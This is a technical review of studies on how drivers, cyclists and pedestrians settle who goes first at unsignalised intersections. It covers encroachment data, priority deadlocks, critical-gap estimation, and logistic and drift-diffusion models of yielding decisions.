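A driver without priority may also lawfully go first if the other car is far enough away. Smith, Bjelkemyr and colleagues (2009) asked how far that is, among other questions, in *IVSS Intersection accidents*, a Swedish project to inform the design of in-car safety systems. They filmed 626 hours of traffic at Sävenäs, a three-way intersection near Göteborg with a 50 km/h limit and a yield sign on the side road, and 95 hours at Jung, where side roads with stop signs meet the E20 highway and the limit is 70 km/h. Software extracted each car's path from the video.

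Smith and colleagues call it an encroachment when a car crosses or merges ahead of another that has the right of way and is already close to the intersection. At Sävenäs, 8 per cent of the recorded traffic situations offered an opportunity for this, and in most types of encounter more than 20 per cent of drivers with the opportunity encroached. At Jung, 28 per cent of situations offered an opportunity, and 9 per cent of drivers who had one encroached. The project report also gives a rate of 3 per cent for Jung, which fits the counts if it refers to all recorded situations and not only to those with an opportunity. Smith and colleagues attribute the restraint at Jung to the speed of the traffic and the width of the highway.

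Most encroachments were not near misses. When a car turned left across the path of a car going straight at Sävenäs, the average post-encroachment time was 2.4 s if the two cars came from opposite directions and 2.7 s if the turning car came from the side road. At 50 km/h, a car travels 33 m and 38 m in those times. So an encroachment rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a fifth of drivers ignored the yield sign, and it is not comparable with the violation rates in Limburg.

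Jung reports on encounters between two drivers who both face a stop sign. A driver going straight across the highway from the west has priority over an oncoming driver turning left, yet the turning driver went first in 67 per cent of these encounters. Drivers could have been going in the order they reached the stop line. But when the left-turning driver came from the west, the turning driver never went first, so a local habit or a fault in the processing seems at least as likely.

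To find the lag at which drivers switch from waiting to going, Smith and colleagues had to decide when a driver makes the choice. They assumed that drivers choose at the point where their car is slowest, since those who go accelerate from there. They used thousands of left turns to work out where on the approach this point typically lies. They then measured the lag to the car with priority at that point and used logistic regression to find the lag at which half of the drivers went.

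At Sävenäs, drivers turning left across oncoming traffic were evenly split between going first and giving way at a lag of 4.75 s. For left turns out of the side road, the even split came at longer lags of 5.9 to 7.8 s, depending on the other car's path. Smith and colleagues suggest that a driver turning off the main road is often still rolling and so needs less time. At Jung, the even split came at 5.6 s for turns across oncoming traffic, 6.3 s for left turns from a side road across the path of a car on the highway, and 5.0 s for merging. The Jung estimates are much less certain because each is based on 47 to 74 encounters, compared with 1,198 to 5,125 at Sävenäs.

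The even splits lay at 55 to 69 m at Sävenäs and 110 to 130 m at Jung, about twice as far. They differed much less between the two sites when measured in seconds. Smith and colleagues nevertheless prefer distance, because a driver or a sensor can perceive it directly, while calculating a time requires assuming constant speed. However, their results suggest that a threshold in seconds would transfer better from one crossing to another.

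The weak point is the assumed moment of decision. The speeds suggest that some drivers decided further back, at a longer lag than the one in the data. At Sävenäs, drivers turning left off the main road who had to yield approached more slowly than those with no other car around, sometimes by 5 km/h or more, so their yielding was often visible before the point of lowest speed.

The same project ran five experiments in a desktop simulator where several people could drive at once. In the first two, volunteers drove freely through replicas of Sävenäs, and few of them chose to turn in front of a car with priority. The researchers then staged encroachments by scripting other cars to turn across the participant's path. After a single such encounter, participants slowed down in advance and let the other car go. Because their speeds at the replica varied far more than those of real drivers at Sävenäs,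 the experiments are weak evidence of how often drivers yield on the road. They do show how quickly a driver with the right of way will stop relying on it. A driver who has just had an unpleasant encounter may yield at an arrival offset that would normally have let that driver go first.

### When drivers give their priority away

Drivers with priority sometimes let others in without being asked to. *Modeling Informal Driver Interaction and Priority Behavior in Smart-City Traffic Systems* (2025) is an attempt to quantify such behaviour as "psychological priority", which covers any case where a driver takes or receives priority that the rules do not grant. One observer watched a single busy intersection in Prešov, Slovakia, for twelve hours, looking for signs such as eye contact, head movements, a car's position or brief acceleration. The researchers call the intersection uncontrolled, but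 it had signed major and minor flows. The records also show whether another road user had let the vehicle in, and buses made up a considerable share of those let in.

The researchers report 28 interactions and count 22 of them (79 per cent) as psychological priority, though elsewhere they describe all 28 that way. Twelve hours at a busy crossing must have produced far more than 28 meetings between drivers, so the percentage depends heavily on which ones the observer thought clear enough to include. The 28 can hardly be a random sample, and even if they were, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60 and 90 per cent.

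The main claim is that standard calculations overestimate waiting times because they leave psychological priority out. To support it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 28 cases:

observed wait = 0.87 × calculated wait + 3.54 s

For one traffic flow, this shortens the calculated wait by less than a second, from 34.1 s to 33.2 s. Below a calculated wait of about 27 s, the line gives a longer wait than the standard method, contrary to the claim. Psychological priority is not a variable in the equation, so the good fit cannot show that it causes the difference. The remaining evidence is an observation that drivers at one crossing repeatedly let others go ahead. Nobody recorded arrival times there, so the observation cannot be used to predict when drivers are likely to do so.

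### When every driver must yield

Under priority to the right, three cars meeting at a T-junction can all have to yield, as can four cars on four approaches. Suppose one car comes from the left and goes straight on, while the cars from the right and from the bottom of the T both turn left. The car from the left must yield to the one at the bottom, and the one at the bottom must yield to the one from the right, because each must give way to the car on its right. The car from the right turns across the path of oncoming traffic, so it must yield to the car from the left. This is a legal deadlock whether or not the cars come to a standstill. Imbsweiler and colleagues observed one intersection for five hours and classed 9 per cent of the interactions as deadlocks.

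In *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Strelau and Deml tested whether drivers recognise the situation. They showed 140 people simulated videos of an approach to such a junction from each of the three directions. All three cars slowed in the same way from 25 m out, and the video ended one second before they stopped. The cars were due to arrive at practically the same time, so viewers could not use timing to judge who would go first. Everyone stated how likely they were to go first, and some also answered a question about the other cars.

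Of the answers from participants who had to say who had priority, only 6 per cent correctly identified a deadlock. Even with a diagram and unlimited time, only 16 per cent of all participants got it right. The most common mistake was to give priority to the car from the right, which happened in 81 per cent of answers from participants approaching from the bottom. Participants who made this mistake applied the right-hand rule but forgot that a left-turning driver must yield to oncoming traffic.

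Their stated intentions partly followed these beliefs. Participants were most willing to go first when they came from the right and least willing when they came from the bottom. Those who thought they had priority gave a high likelihood of going first. Those who recognised the deadlock were about as inclined to wait as those who thought another car had priority, and the difference was not significant. The average stated likelihood of going first was 21 per cent. In a real deadlock one of the three drivers has to go first, so the likelihoods for the three positions should add up to about 100 per cent, but they total only 63. Either people understate their readiness to go, or each expects someone else to go first.

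Strelau and Deml's videos stopped before any car moved off, so they rely on earlier studies to explain how a deadlock ends. Imbsweiler found that drivers resolve deadlocks mainly by accelerating or slowing down, seldom use the horn or gestures, and feel more comfortable when someone else goes first. At a narrow passage with only two cars, however, drivers preferred to go first. An earlier study by Strelau and Deml found that drivers tend to follow a car that enters shortly before them, so one car rolling forward may be enough to break the deadlock. Based on the drivers' answers, Strelau and Deml think the car from the right is best placed to move first, because the other drivers most often expect it to go.

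## Estimating the probability of yielding from arrival times

Drivers turning left at Sävenäs went first about half the time when an oncoming car was 4.75 s away. A forecast also needs the probability that a driver goes first when the car is 4 s or 6 s away, and how much speed, priority and the driver's own habits change that probability. Traffic engineers first drew curves of this probability for drivers waiting at a stop line. Models of two moving cars mostly use the same mathematics but apply it to a different quantity.

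### The critical gap

The critical gap is the gap that a waiting driver is as likely to accept as to reject. In *Revisiting Driver Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, Nabaee, Moore and Hurwitz explain that capacity calculations define it more strictly, as the shortest gap that drivers will use. Under this definition, every driver accepts all longer gaps and rejects all shorter ones. This simplifies the arithmetic, but they note that real drivers are less uniform.

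Nobody can directly observe a driver's critical gap, which is the shortest gap the driver would accept. If a driver rejects gaps of 3 s and 5 s and then accepts one of 8 s, their critical gap was somewhere between 5 and 8 s, assuming it did not change during the wait. One simple way to estimate the critical gap for a group of drivers is to pool all their gaps and find the length at which the number of shorter accepted gaps equals the number of longer rejected gaps. For example, if 40 accepted gaps were shorter than 6 s and 40 rejected gaps were longer than 6 s, the estimate would be 6 s.

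Pooling gives cautious drivers too much weight because they reject more gaps before going, perhaps six where a bold driver rejects one. The pooled estimate therefore tends to be too long. To avoid this, another method uses only two numbers per driver, the longest rejected gap and the accepted one, and finds the distribution of personal thresholds that makes those pairs most probable.

Nabaee and colleagues recorded about 875 drivers and more than 2,400 gaps at three T-junctions in Oregon with stop signs on the side road. Drivers rejected nearly two gaps for each one they accepted. The average accepted gap for left turns varied between 7.2 and 8.8 s with the time of day. The researchers removed gaps over 15 s, but the average still includes long gaps that almost anyone would take, so it is not the critical gap. Left-turning drivers accepted gaps that were 1.17 s shorter on average when another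 vehicle was waiting behind them and 0.85 s shorter when they had passengers, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant.

Drivers who had waited longer also accepted shorter gaps. Traffic may explain part of this, since dense traffic causes long waits and offers few long gaps. Zhou (2014) avoided this problem by modelling the probability that a driver accepts a gap of a given length. That probability rose with the number and average length of the gaps the driver had already rejected. Differences in caution alone would produce the opposite pattern, because cautious drivers reject more gaps and longer ones, so waiting probably does make drivers willing to accept shorter gaps.

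Drivers do not judge gaps by time alone. *How Sure is the Driver?* gives a formula fitted to the choices of 17 drivers who had to decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car:

log-odds of going = −2.175 + 0.186 × time to arrival + 0.0194 × distance

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds and are zero when going and waiting are equally likely. This happens when the oncoming car is 4.6 s away if it travels at 15 m/s, but 3.8 s away if it travels at 20 m/s, so drivers accepted less time in front of a faster car. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a simulator study, likewise found that more time and more distance each raised the chance of going. Even if a threshold in seconds transfers better between crossings, distance can still matter at any one of them.

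The critical gap suits a waiting driver because only that driver is deciding. The driver is stationary at a known place, and the traffic on the main road sets the length of the gap whether or not the driver takes it. When two cars are both moving, the gap isn't fixed, because the time available to car B depends on when car A arrives, and A's driver can change that while watching what B does.

Gap acceptance also assumes that entering drivers do not disturb the main stream. *Analysis and Modeling of Crossing Behavior at Urban Intersections in China* (2010) describes many cases of gap-forcing, in which a driver enters a gap that is too short and relies on the other driver to make room. The usual theory does not cover these cases, and the length of the gap before the manoeuvre is then a poor predictor of who will go first.

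### From an arrival offset to a probability

For two moving cars, the arrival offset can take the place of the gap. Let P be the probability that the earlier car proceeds first. If the cars are otherwise equal, P should be 0.5 at an offset of zero and rise with the offset, but it can never exceed 1. A straight line would break that limit sooner or later. The logistic model avoids this by drawing the straight line for the log-odds, which can take any value:

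ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + k × offset

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + k × offset)))

The slope k sets how quickly the outcome becomes more certain as the offset grows. The constant b is a bias for or against the earlier car that remains even when both would arrive together. The table uses an invented slope of 1.5 per second, first with b = 0 and then with b = −1 to represent rules that favour the other car.

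| Arrival offset | P with no bias | P with priority against the earlier car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 s | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 2 s | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Each extra second of lead multiplies a car's odds of going first by e^1.5, or about 4.5. If car A would arrive one second before car B, its probability of going first is 0.82. If B has priority because it comes from the right, that probability falls to 0.62. A would then need a lead of 0.67 s for an even chance of going first, which is the priority term divided by the slope. The same division converts any other term in such a model into seconds, which helps when comparing studies.

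This simple version leaves out how close the cars are. If A and B hold their speeds, the offset stays at one second and P stays at 0.82 throughout the approach, even though A passes its last stopping point while B can still stop. A modeller can add speed and distance as further terms, or fit a separate model at each moment, say 3, 2 and 1 s before arrival, and see when the forecasts become good. (Some models instead follow the decision as it develops over time.)

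Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Researchers then often report accuracy, the share of encounters in which the outcome with the higher predicted probability occurred. Accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because at the signed crossing in Limburg the priority rule alone gave the correct prediction 92 per cent of the time.

Another common score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model assigns a randomly chosen driver who yielded a higher probability of yielding than a randomly chosen driver who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Neither score shows whether drivers given a 0.82 probability of yielding do so 82 per cent of the time, which matters for weighing the risk of a wrong prediction.

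### Cars meeting cars

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2015) studied the simplest case, two cars going straight, in *Logit-based analysis of drivers' crossing behavior at unsignalized intersections in China*. They filmed 305 encounters at a crossing in Kunming, where usually neither driver stops fully and one gradually moves in while responding to the other. They fitted logistic models to the cars' movements to estimate when the drivers had decided. Drivers from the right had decided by 1.3 s before reaching the crossing point, and most drivers from the left by 1.1 s before. The speed difference between the cars influenced the decision most.

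Speed difference and arrival offset are closely related. If both cars are 10 m from the crossing point, one at 5 m/s and the other at 4 m/s, the faster car will arrive half a second earlier. But if the distances differ, the faster car may arrive later. A low speed can also mean that the driver has already begun to yield, so speed difference may predict yielding partly because it is measured late.

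A forecast 1.3 s ahead leaves little time to act. Suppose both cars travel at 10 m/s and would arrive together. With braking of 7 m/s², stopping takes up 0.7 s of that time, which leaves 0.6 s to recognise the situation and apply the brakes. A human driver who needs a full second to react would be too late. At 5 m/s, the same driver would need about 1.3 s, which is all the time available.

An earlier Kunming study, *Preempt or yield?* (2014), examined 150 encounters in which a driver going straight met a turning vehicle that merged into the same path. It used a classification tree, which sorts encounters by a sequence of cut-off values instead of adding up weighted terms. The results were similar. Drivers decided 1.3 to 1.5 s before the merging point, and speed difference mattered most, though the turning vehicle's speed and distance also mattered. The logistic formula is less likely to have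 produced this order of importance, since a different method gave the same one, but both studies come from one city. *Logit-Based Merging Behavior Model for Uncontrolled Intersections in China* (2014) applies the logistic form to the same kind of merging encounter.

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Driver Behaviors at Urban Crossroad Interactions*, Chan and Liu (2020) calculate each car's probability of yielding from both cars' speeds and distances to the intersection. These four numbers determine the arrival offset and each car's required deceleration, so the model can in principle treat a fast car and a slow car differently at the same offset. They tested the model on people driving in a simulated environment, and it was about as accurate as the best existing method. Parameters describing the individual driver were critical to the predictions.

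A logistic model may need a separate timing slope for each approach to the same junction. Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Confident but incomplete*, tested 31 drivers in simulated three-car deadlocks at T-junctions, where one of the other cars sometimes arrived about 2 s later than the rest. For drivers approaching from the left, delaying the car that had priority over them made the odds of driving through first without stopping about 21 times as high as when all three cars arrived together. Over 2 s, this gives a slope of about 1.5 per second, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 2.2. Arrival order made no significant difference for drivers approaching from the right or from the bottom of the T.

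### Cyclists and the difference in arrival time

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have studied one unsignalised crossing three times, on the street and in two simulators. For *How do cyclists interact with motorized vehicles at unsignalized intersections?*, Mohammadi, Bianchi Piccinini and Dozza (2023) recorded the crossing for 14 days and found 105 encounters between one cyclist and one car with nobody else around. On average, the car reached a mark 15 m from the crossing point 1.9 s before the bicycle did. The bicycles were somewhat faster, which would have cut that lead by roughly 0.8 s, to about a second, by the time they met.

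The cyclist passed first in 65 per cent of encounters. Swedish rules required the drivers to give way there, and a forecast based on arrival order alone would often have been wrong. Once the model also included both speeds, the car was more likely to go first the earlier it arrived relative to the bicycle. Higher car speed also favoured the car, while higher bicycle speed favoured the cyclist.

The published coefficients are 5.58 for the arrival difference, 9.42 for car speed and −4.78 for bicycle speed, where positive coefficients favour the car. If they applied per second and per metre per second, the average encounter would have log-odds of about 18, making it virtually certain that the car goes first. The values make sense if the researchers rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range. In that case, a second of arrival difference adds about 0.5 to the log-odds, a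 third of the invented slope of 1.5, and an extra 1 m/s of car speed adds about 1.6.

Mohammadi and colleagues also coded what the cyclist was doing 8 to 12 m before the crossing point. Cyclists who kept pedalling had about three times the odds of going first. Looking towards the car was also statistically significant, but its meaning is unclear. According to the coding described in the article, cyclists who looked were more likely to go first, but in the discussion the researchers also treat looking, together with a stop in pedalling, as a sign of yielding.

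The model correctly predicted 83 per cent of outcomes when the researchers tested it on each case after fitting it to all the others. The 136 cases included 105 real ones and 31 synthetic ones, which the researchers added to balance the outcomes. Because the synthetic cases are blends of real ones, a test case may have closely resembled some of the cases used for fitting, which would make the test too easy.

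In *Understanding the interaction between cyclists and motorized vehicles at unsignalized intersections* (2024), the same three researchers had 25 people ride through a virtual copy of the crossing. The riders would have arrived 1.2, 2.5 or 3.5 s before the car. A larger lead made them less likely to yield, as on the street (coefficient −2.68, 95 per cent interval −4.86 to −0.5). Although they had priority, they went first only 27 per cent of the time.

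The simulated crossing had the same layout and average speeds as the real one, but the bias had changed enough to reverse the usual outcome. The simulated car was driverless, had tinted windows and never gave way in the trials the researchers analysed. When the riders were asked to compare the ride with real life, 28 per cent said the lack of eye contact or communication had made them more cautious. A constant estimated on the street would therefore have given badly wrong predictions in the simulator, even though timing affected yielding in the same direction.

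Mohammadi, Bruneau and Dozza (2026), in *Modeling vehicle-cyclists' interactions to support automated driving and advanced driving assistance systems*, then tested drivers in the same scenario, where the car would always have arrived 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 s before the cyclist. Drivers yielded more often when their lead was smaller, when a parked truck hid less of the cyclist's approach, and when they looked at the cyclist sooner. They yielded less often at higher speed. Because of motion sickness, the analysis included only 25 of the 58 participants. The researchers also checked the model against the same data they had used to fit it, so this check doesn't measure how well the model predicts other drivers.

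In *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, Mohammadi, Kalantari and Markkula (2025) found that truck and taxi drivers were less likely to yield to cyclists than drivers of passenger cars. They also found that behavioural game models, in which each road user accounts for the other's choice, predicted cyclists' decisions better than logistic models did.

### An e-scooter on a test track

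*The right turn* (Rasch, Morando and Thalya, 2025) provides the clearest set of coefficients. In the experiment, 25 drivers were asked to turn right across a cycle path while a dummy on an e-scooter approached at a constant 20 km/h. The drivers yielded in 82 per cent of runs when they approached the turn at 30 km/h and in 53 per cent when they approached at 50 km/h. The model used 141 runs.

The researchers did not assume that the car would keep its speed. They projected its arrival by letting it brake at 2 m/s² and take the turn at 10 km/h, as a driver going round the corner would have to do anyway. This keeps ordinary slowing for the turn from looking like yielding. Converted from standardised units, their formula for an average driver is

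log-odds of yielding = 1.95 − 1.47 × (lead − 0.91) − 0.52 × (speed − 11.2)

where the lead is how many seconds earlier the car would arrive than the e-scooter and speed is in metres per second. The slope of 1.47 per second is almost the same as the invented 1.5. The average driver was as likely to yield as not with a lead of 3.2 s when approaching at 30 km/h, but with a lead of only 1.3 s at 50 km/h. Since every driver had to slow to turning speed in any case, the effort of stopping from a higher speed cannot fully explain this. Rasch and colleagues point out that faster drivers had less time to assess where the e-scooter was.

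Drivers also differed widely. Eight yielded every time and one never did. In the model, the standard deviation between drivers is 2.09 in log-odds, equivalent to 1.4 s of arrival difference. Predicting whether an unknown driver will yield requires averaging over this variation, which flattens the curve. By a standard approximation, the slope falls from 1.47 to about 0.9 per second, so a gap that is enough to predict a known driver's choice may leave considerable doubt about an unknown driver's.

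Rasch and colleagues predicted whether each driver would yield using a model fitted to the other drivers. The predictions were 82 per cent accurate, compared with 67 per cent for always predicting that the driver yields, and the AUC was 0.94. However, they had removed three runs, too few to analyse, in which the e-scooter hit the car because the driver expected it to slow down. A good forecast would be most useful in encounters like these.

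### When drivers respond to a pedestrian

Dozza, Boda and colleagues (2020), in *How do drivers negotiate intersections with pedestrians?*, modelled when drivers respond rather than whether they yield. In 3,171 simulator trials with 88 drivers, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. Drivers released the accelerator completely in 99.8 per cent of trials and braked in 89 per cent, so the decision itself hardly varied.

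Dozza and colleagues infer that drivers may judge the situation more by the pedestrian's arrival time than by their own. When drivers began braking, the pedestrian was about 2.8 s from the centre of the intersection whether the car's set speed was 20 or 60 km/h. The car's time-to-collision at that moment fell from about 4.3 s at the lower speed to 3.0 s at the higher.

This steadier measure also varied with visibility. Pedestrians from the far side came into view 8 s before a possible collision, and those from the near side 4 s before. Drivers released the accelerator when far-side pedestrians were about 5.5 s away and near-side pedestrians 3.9 s away. Each driver made 39 runs, and in 7 per cent of trials the driver reacted before the pedestrian had appeared, so some of the timing reflects drivers expecting a pedestrian.

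### New drivers, new crossings and late forecasts

A model that predicts well for new drivers can still fail at another crossing, where the priority rule, the view and local habits differ. Among these studies of who goes first, the one by Lu and colleagues stands out because it used a second crossing for validation.

| Study | What the test used | When the forecast is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 68 encounters at a separate crossing | 1.1 to 1.3 s before the crossing point |
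| Chan and Liu | People driving in a simulated environment | From the current speeds and distances |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, on the street | One case left out at a time, same crossing | 8 m before the crossing point, about 2 s for an average cyclist |
| Rasch and colleagues | One driver left out at a time, same track | When braking starts, on average 9 to 12 s before the car's projected arrival |
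| Strelau and Deml | Nine drivers left out, same type of simulated junction | 10 m before the conflict zone, 1.2 s at 30 km/h |

The warning on the test track is long partly because the slow turn adds to the projected arrival time. It also relies on a brake pedal signal that the car's own warning system can read, but another road user has to wait until the change in speed becomes visible.

Strelau and Deml used a random forest, which combines the votes of many classification trees, to predict whether drivers would go first without stopping. It was right in 91 per cent of encounters with nine drivers who were not in its training data. Always predicting a stop would have been right in 83 per cent. The classifier never wrongly predicted that a driver would go first, but it identified only 12 of the 26 who did. The other 14 errors are dangerous for someone about to enter the same junction, because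 the classifier predicted a stop and the driver went first. Its most important input was the distance between the driver's car and the car with priority, measured 10 m before the conflict zone, so the classifier also depended on late information.

Features of the site can also help considerably in predicting who yields. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) includes a logistic model that predicts whether drivers yield to pedestrians. Its predictors include the width of the crossing, the presence of parking lots and the distance to the nearest school, and it reached an AUC of 0.88 on test data. When the data cover few places, however, such features may do little more than identify the crossing.

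In the first version of the model in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, an extra second of time gap multiplied the odds of yielding by 19. The variable for electronic traffic enforcement ("ePolice") multiplied them by more than 150,000, and each additional lane divided them by about 5,000. Effects that large usually mean that a variable separates the outcomes almost perfectly in the sample, as it would if drivers at one crossing nearly always yielded and drivers at another hardly ever did. The study held back a quarter of its data for validation, but if that quarter came from the same crossings, the model could predict it well by relying on differences between those crossings.

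## How two drivers settle the order while approaching

Logistic models have no term for how long a driver takes to decide, and they treat the other driver's behaviour as given. Other models describe how the decision develops during the approach, and some include two drivers who react to each other.

Much of the evidence for these models comes from merging lanes and narrow passages rather than crossings. In all three, two drivers want the same piece of road and one has to wait. But after a merge, one car follows the other, and in a narrow passage the cars meet head-on, while at a crossing the conflict ends once the first car has left the shared piece of road.

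### Evidence that builds up to a decision

The drift-diffusion model comes from laboratory research on quick choices between two options. Applied to traffic, it assumes that a driver keeps a running total of evidence, x, which rises when the scene favours going and falls when it favours yielding. Random noise pushes the total up and down as well. The driver decides to go when x reaches an upper bound and to yield when it reaches a lower one. Over a short time dt, the total changes by

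dx = s dt + σ dW

where s is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up, and σ dW is the noise. A starting point above zero represents a prior leaning towards going. The measured response time also includes a few tenths of a second for seeing the other car and moving a foot or finger.

If the drift is constant, the total starts at zero, the bounds are B and −B and the noise σ is 1, two standard formulas follow:

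P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Bs))

mean decision time = (B / s) × tanh(Bs)

The first formula is the logistic curve again, with log-odds of 2Bs. If s rises linearly with the arrival offset, this model and a logistic one give the same probabilities of who goes first. The second formula is what this model adds to the logistic one. The table gives the results of both formulas for bounds of 1.

| Drift towards going | P(go) | Mean decision time |
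|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 s |

We would therefore expect drivers to take longer to decide when the evidence is balanced than when it is clear. In a close encounter, the driver of a car that is still holding its speed may not have decided yet.

In traffic the evidence changes while the driver is deciding. For a driver waiting to turn left, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula made the drift depend on the oncoming car in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*:

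s = α × (TTI + β × distance − θ)

Here β sets how much a metre of distance counts relative to a second of time, θ is the point where going and waiting balance, and α sets how strongly the evidence moves the total. TTI and distance both shrink as the car approaches, so the evidence shifts towards waiting.

They also let the bounds narrow as time runs out, which modellers call collapsing bounds:

bound = ± b₀ / (1 + e^(−k × (TTI − τ)))

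The bounds are close to b₀ when plenty of time is left, fall to half that height when the oncoming car's TTI reaches τ, and then approach zero. This represents urgency. A driver who keeps weighing the evidence until the gap has closed can no longer go, so it makes sense to decide on less evidence when time is short.

### Left turns from a stop line

To test the model, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula had 16 people drive through a virtual town and make 120 left turns each. Drivers had to stop at the line before turning. When they stopped, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away with a TTI of 4, 5 or 6 s and kept a constant speed. This fixed the start of the decision, which is hard to identify on a real approach. It also made some of the oncoming cars unusually fast, since a car that covers 150 m in 4 s is travelling at 135 km/h.

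The drivers went first in 47 per cent of the 1,878 turns analysed. Those who went took longer to press the accelerator when the oncoming car had a longer TTI, while its distance had no detectable effect on their response time. Fixed bounds predict the opposite, because a longer TTI is stronger evidence for going and should lead to a faster decision. Narrowing bounds can explain the result. With 4 s left the bounds are already low, so a driver who is going to go does so almost at once, whereas a driver with 6 s has time to look for longer.

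Two simpler versions with fixed bounds, one with constant drift and one with changing drift, predicted the choices equally well, but neither reproduced the effect of TTI on response time. If the researchers had recorded only who went first, they would have had no reason to prefer the more complicated model.

The full model has eight free parameters. When it was fitted to each driver separately, it captured the response times of all sixteen drivers but described one driver's choices poorly. Zgonnikov and colleagues also fitted it to the group averages in eight of the nine combinations of time and distance, then predicted the ninth. The predictions were good except for the response time when drivers went in front of the car at 135 km/h.

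Response times could help an observer at a real junction predict who will wait. The researchers discarded only one turn for a response time over 2 s, so a driver who had not moved by then was almost certainly waiting. A logistic model based on the initial gap would still give the same probability of going after those 2 s. Drivers who decided to wait gave no sign of when they decided, so predictions about the timing of those decisions remain untested. Some drivers also rolled forward and then stopped again. They may have changed their minds or been inching forward to get away faster afterwards.

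### How good is the evidence for narrowing bounds?

In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to traffic and found mixed support for narrowing bounds. Narrowing bounds improved the fit in one study of pedestrians crossing a road, but not in a later left-turn experiment where the oncoming car sped up or slowed down. *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) used narrowing bounds throughout, but a follow-up found that a fixed bound fitted the same data about as well.

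Two other studies estimated the bounds separately for each traffic condition and found that people needed the least evidence at intermediate values of TTI. Bounds that only narrow as TTI falls cannot produce that pattern. Even if a model with narrowing bounds fit the data better, that would not prove that the bounds narrow, because giving more weight to the evidence as time runs out has much the same effect.

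It is also unclear whether drivers keep one running total or two. *Are you sure?* (2024) compared a single total with a race between separate totals for going and waiting, again in left turns. Bontje and colleagues could not distinguish the two from choices and response times, but the drivers' confidence ratings favoured a single total that keeps building after the decision.

The review gives little reason to replace a logistic model for predicting who goes first. In one comparison it covers, a model with evidence accumulation predicted trajectories better than data-driven models did, but it predicted the decisions no better. Only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on an experimental condition, observations or a data set that was not used to fit it. The field is also small, with 23 of the publications sharing at least one author with the review.

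### Deciding at a narrow passage

In a master's thesis, van Waveren (2026) applied the drift-diffusion model to a road too narrow for two cars to pass, where neither driver has priority. The data came from 36 people in a laboratory and 175 online, who each completed 240 trials. In each trial, they watched a three-second video of an approach to the passage and pressed a key for "drive" or "wait" as quickly as they could. The oncoming car travelled at 25 or 50 km/h and had a TTI of 4, 6 or 8 s.

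The laboratory group chose to drive in 52 per cent of trials and took 1.36 s on average to decide, compared with 46 per cent and 1.11 s online. Both groups drove more often when the TTI was longer and, for a given TTI, when the oncoming car was faster and therefore further away.

Van Waveren's main models all had fixed bounds. They differed in whether the drift combined TTI with the car's distance or its speed, and in whether it included a measure of the car's visual size or how quickly its image grew. The versions with speed usually fitted somewhat better. The best model for the online group had

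s = 0.296 × (TTI + 0.502 × speed − 11.03)

With speed in metres per second, driving and waiting are in balance at a TTI of 7.5 s if the oncoming car travels at 25 km/h, but at only 4.1 s if it travels at 50 km/h. These times correspond to distances of about 52 and 56 m. The viewers were therefore judging almost entirely by distance, and a threshold in seconds taken from one speed would have been badly wrong at the other. (They had three seconds of video and no pedals, which may have encouraged a quick judgement of distance.)

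The formula may also explain why fixed bounds were enough here. At 25 km/h, a TTI of 4 s clearly favors waiting and 8 s is close to the balance point, so viewers should take longer to respond as TTI increases. At 50 km/h, 4 s is close to the balance point instead. Recorded response times did rise with TTI at 25 km/h but showed no such regular pattern at 50 km/h.

The models closely reproduced the shares of "drive" and "wait" but underestimated how long people took to decide, particularly in the two balanced conditions. Many viewers seem to have postponed the decision until they could tell how fast the car was coming. Drivers in close encounters may therefore stay undecided for longer than the models predict.

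Models fitted to the laboratory group also predicted the main patterns in the online group without refitting. When van Waveren left all trials with a given TTI out of the fitting, the predictions for those trials became less accurate but kept the right general shape. The same form of equation could also describe a left-turn experiment, but only with refitted parameters. All the fits pooled the participants, so these results don't show how well the models would predict an individual driver.

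### Two people in the same simulator

In both experiments the other car followed a script. To see what happens when both drivers can respond, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, linked two simulators so that two people could drive in the same virtual scene, and tested nine pairs. Each driver had a view from above of two lanes merging into one and controlled only the accelerator and brake. The two sat in the same room but could not see each other, and music in their headphones kept them from hearing each other. The researchers told them that neither had the right of way.

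The cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could see both cars but not control them. All eleven starting conditions would have led to a collision if both cars had kept their speed after leaving the tunnel. The researchers varied the speed difference (up to 0.8 m/s) and the projected headway (up to 4 m), which is the distance by which one car would lead at the merge point if neither changed speed. The length of a trial implies a speed of roughly 10 m/s, so with a 4 m headway one car would arrive about 0.4 s before the other. Each pair drove every condition ten times, and 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision.

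Even these small differences largely settled who went first. In five of the ten conditions where the cars differed, the same driver merged first in every trial without a collision, whichever pair was driving. A sixth condition had a single exception, and the other four had large majorities. The fitted logistic model, leaving out a small and uncertain bias towards the right-hand driver, was

log-odds of merging first = 1.15 × headway advantage − 3.41 × speed advantage

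in metres and metres per second. One metre of headway multiplied a driver's odds of going first by about 3.2. An advantage of 0.8 m/s in speed reduced the odds as much as losing 2.4 m of headway.

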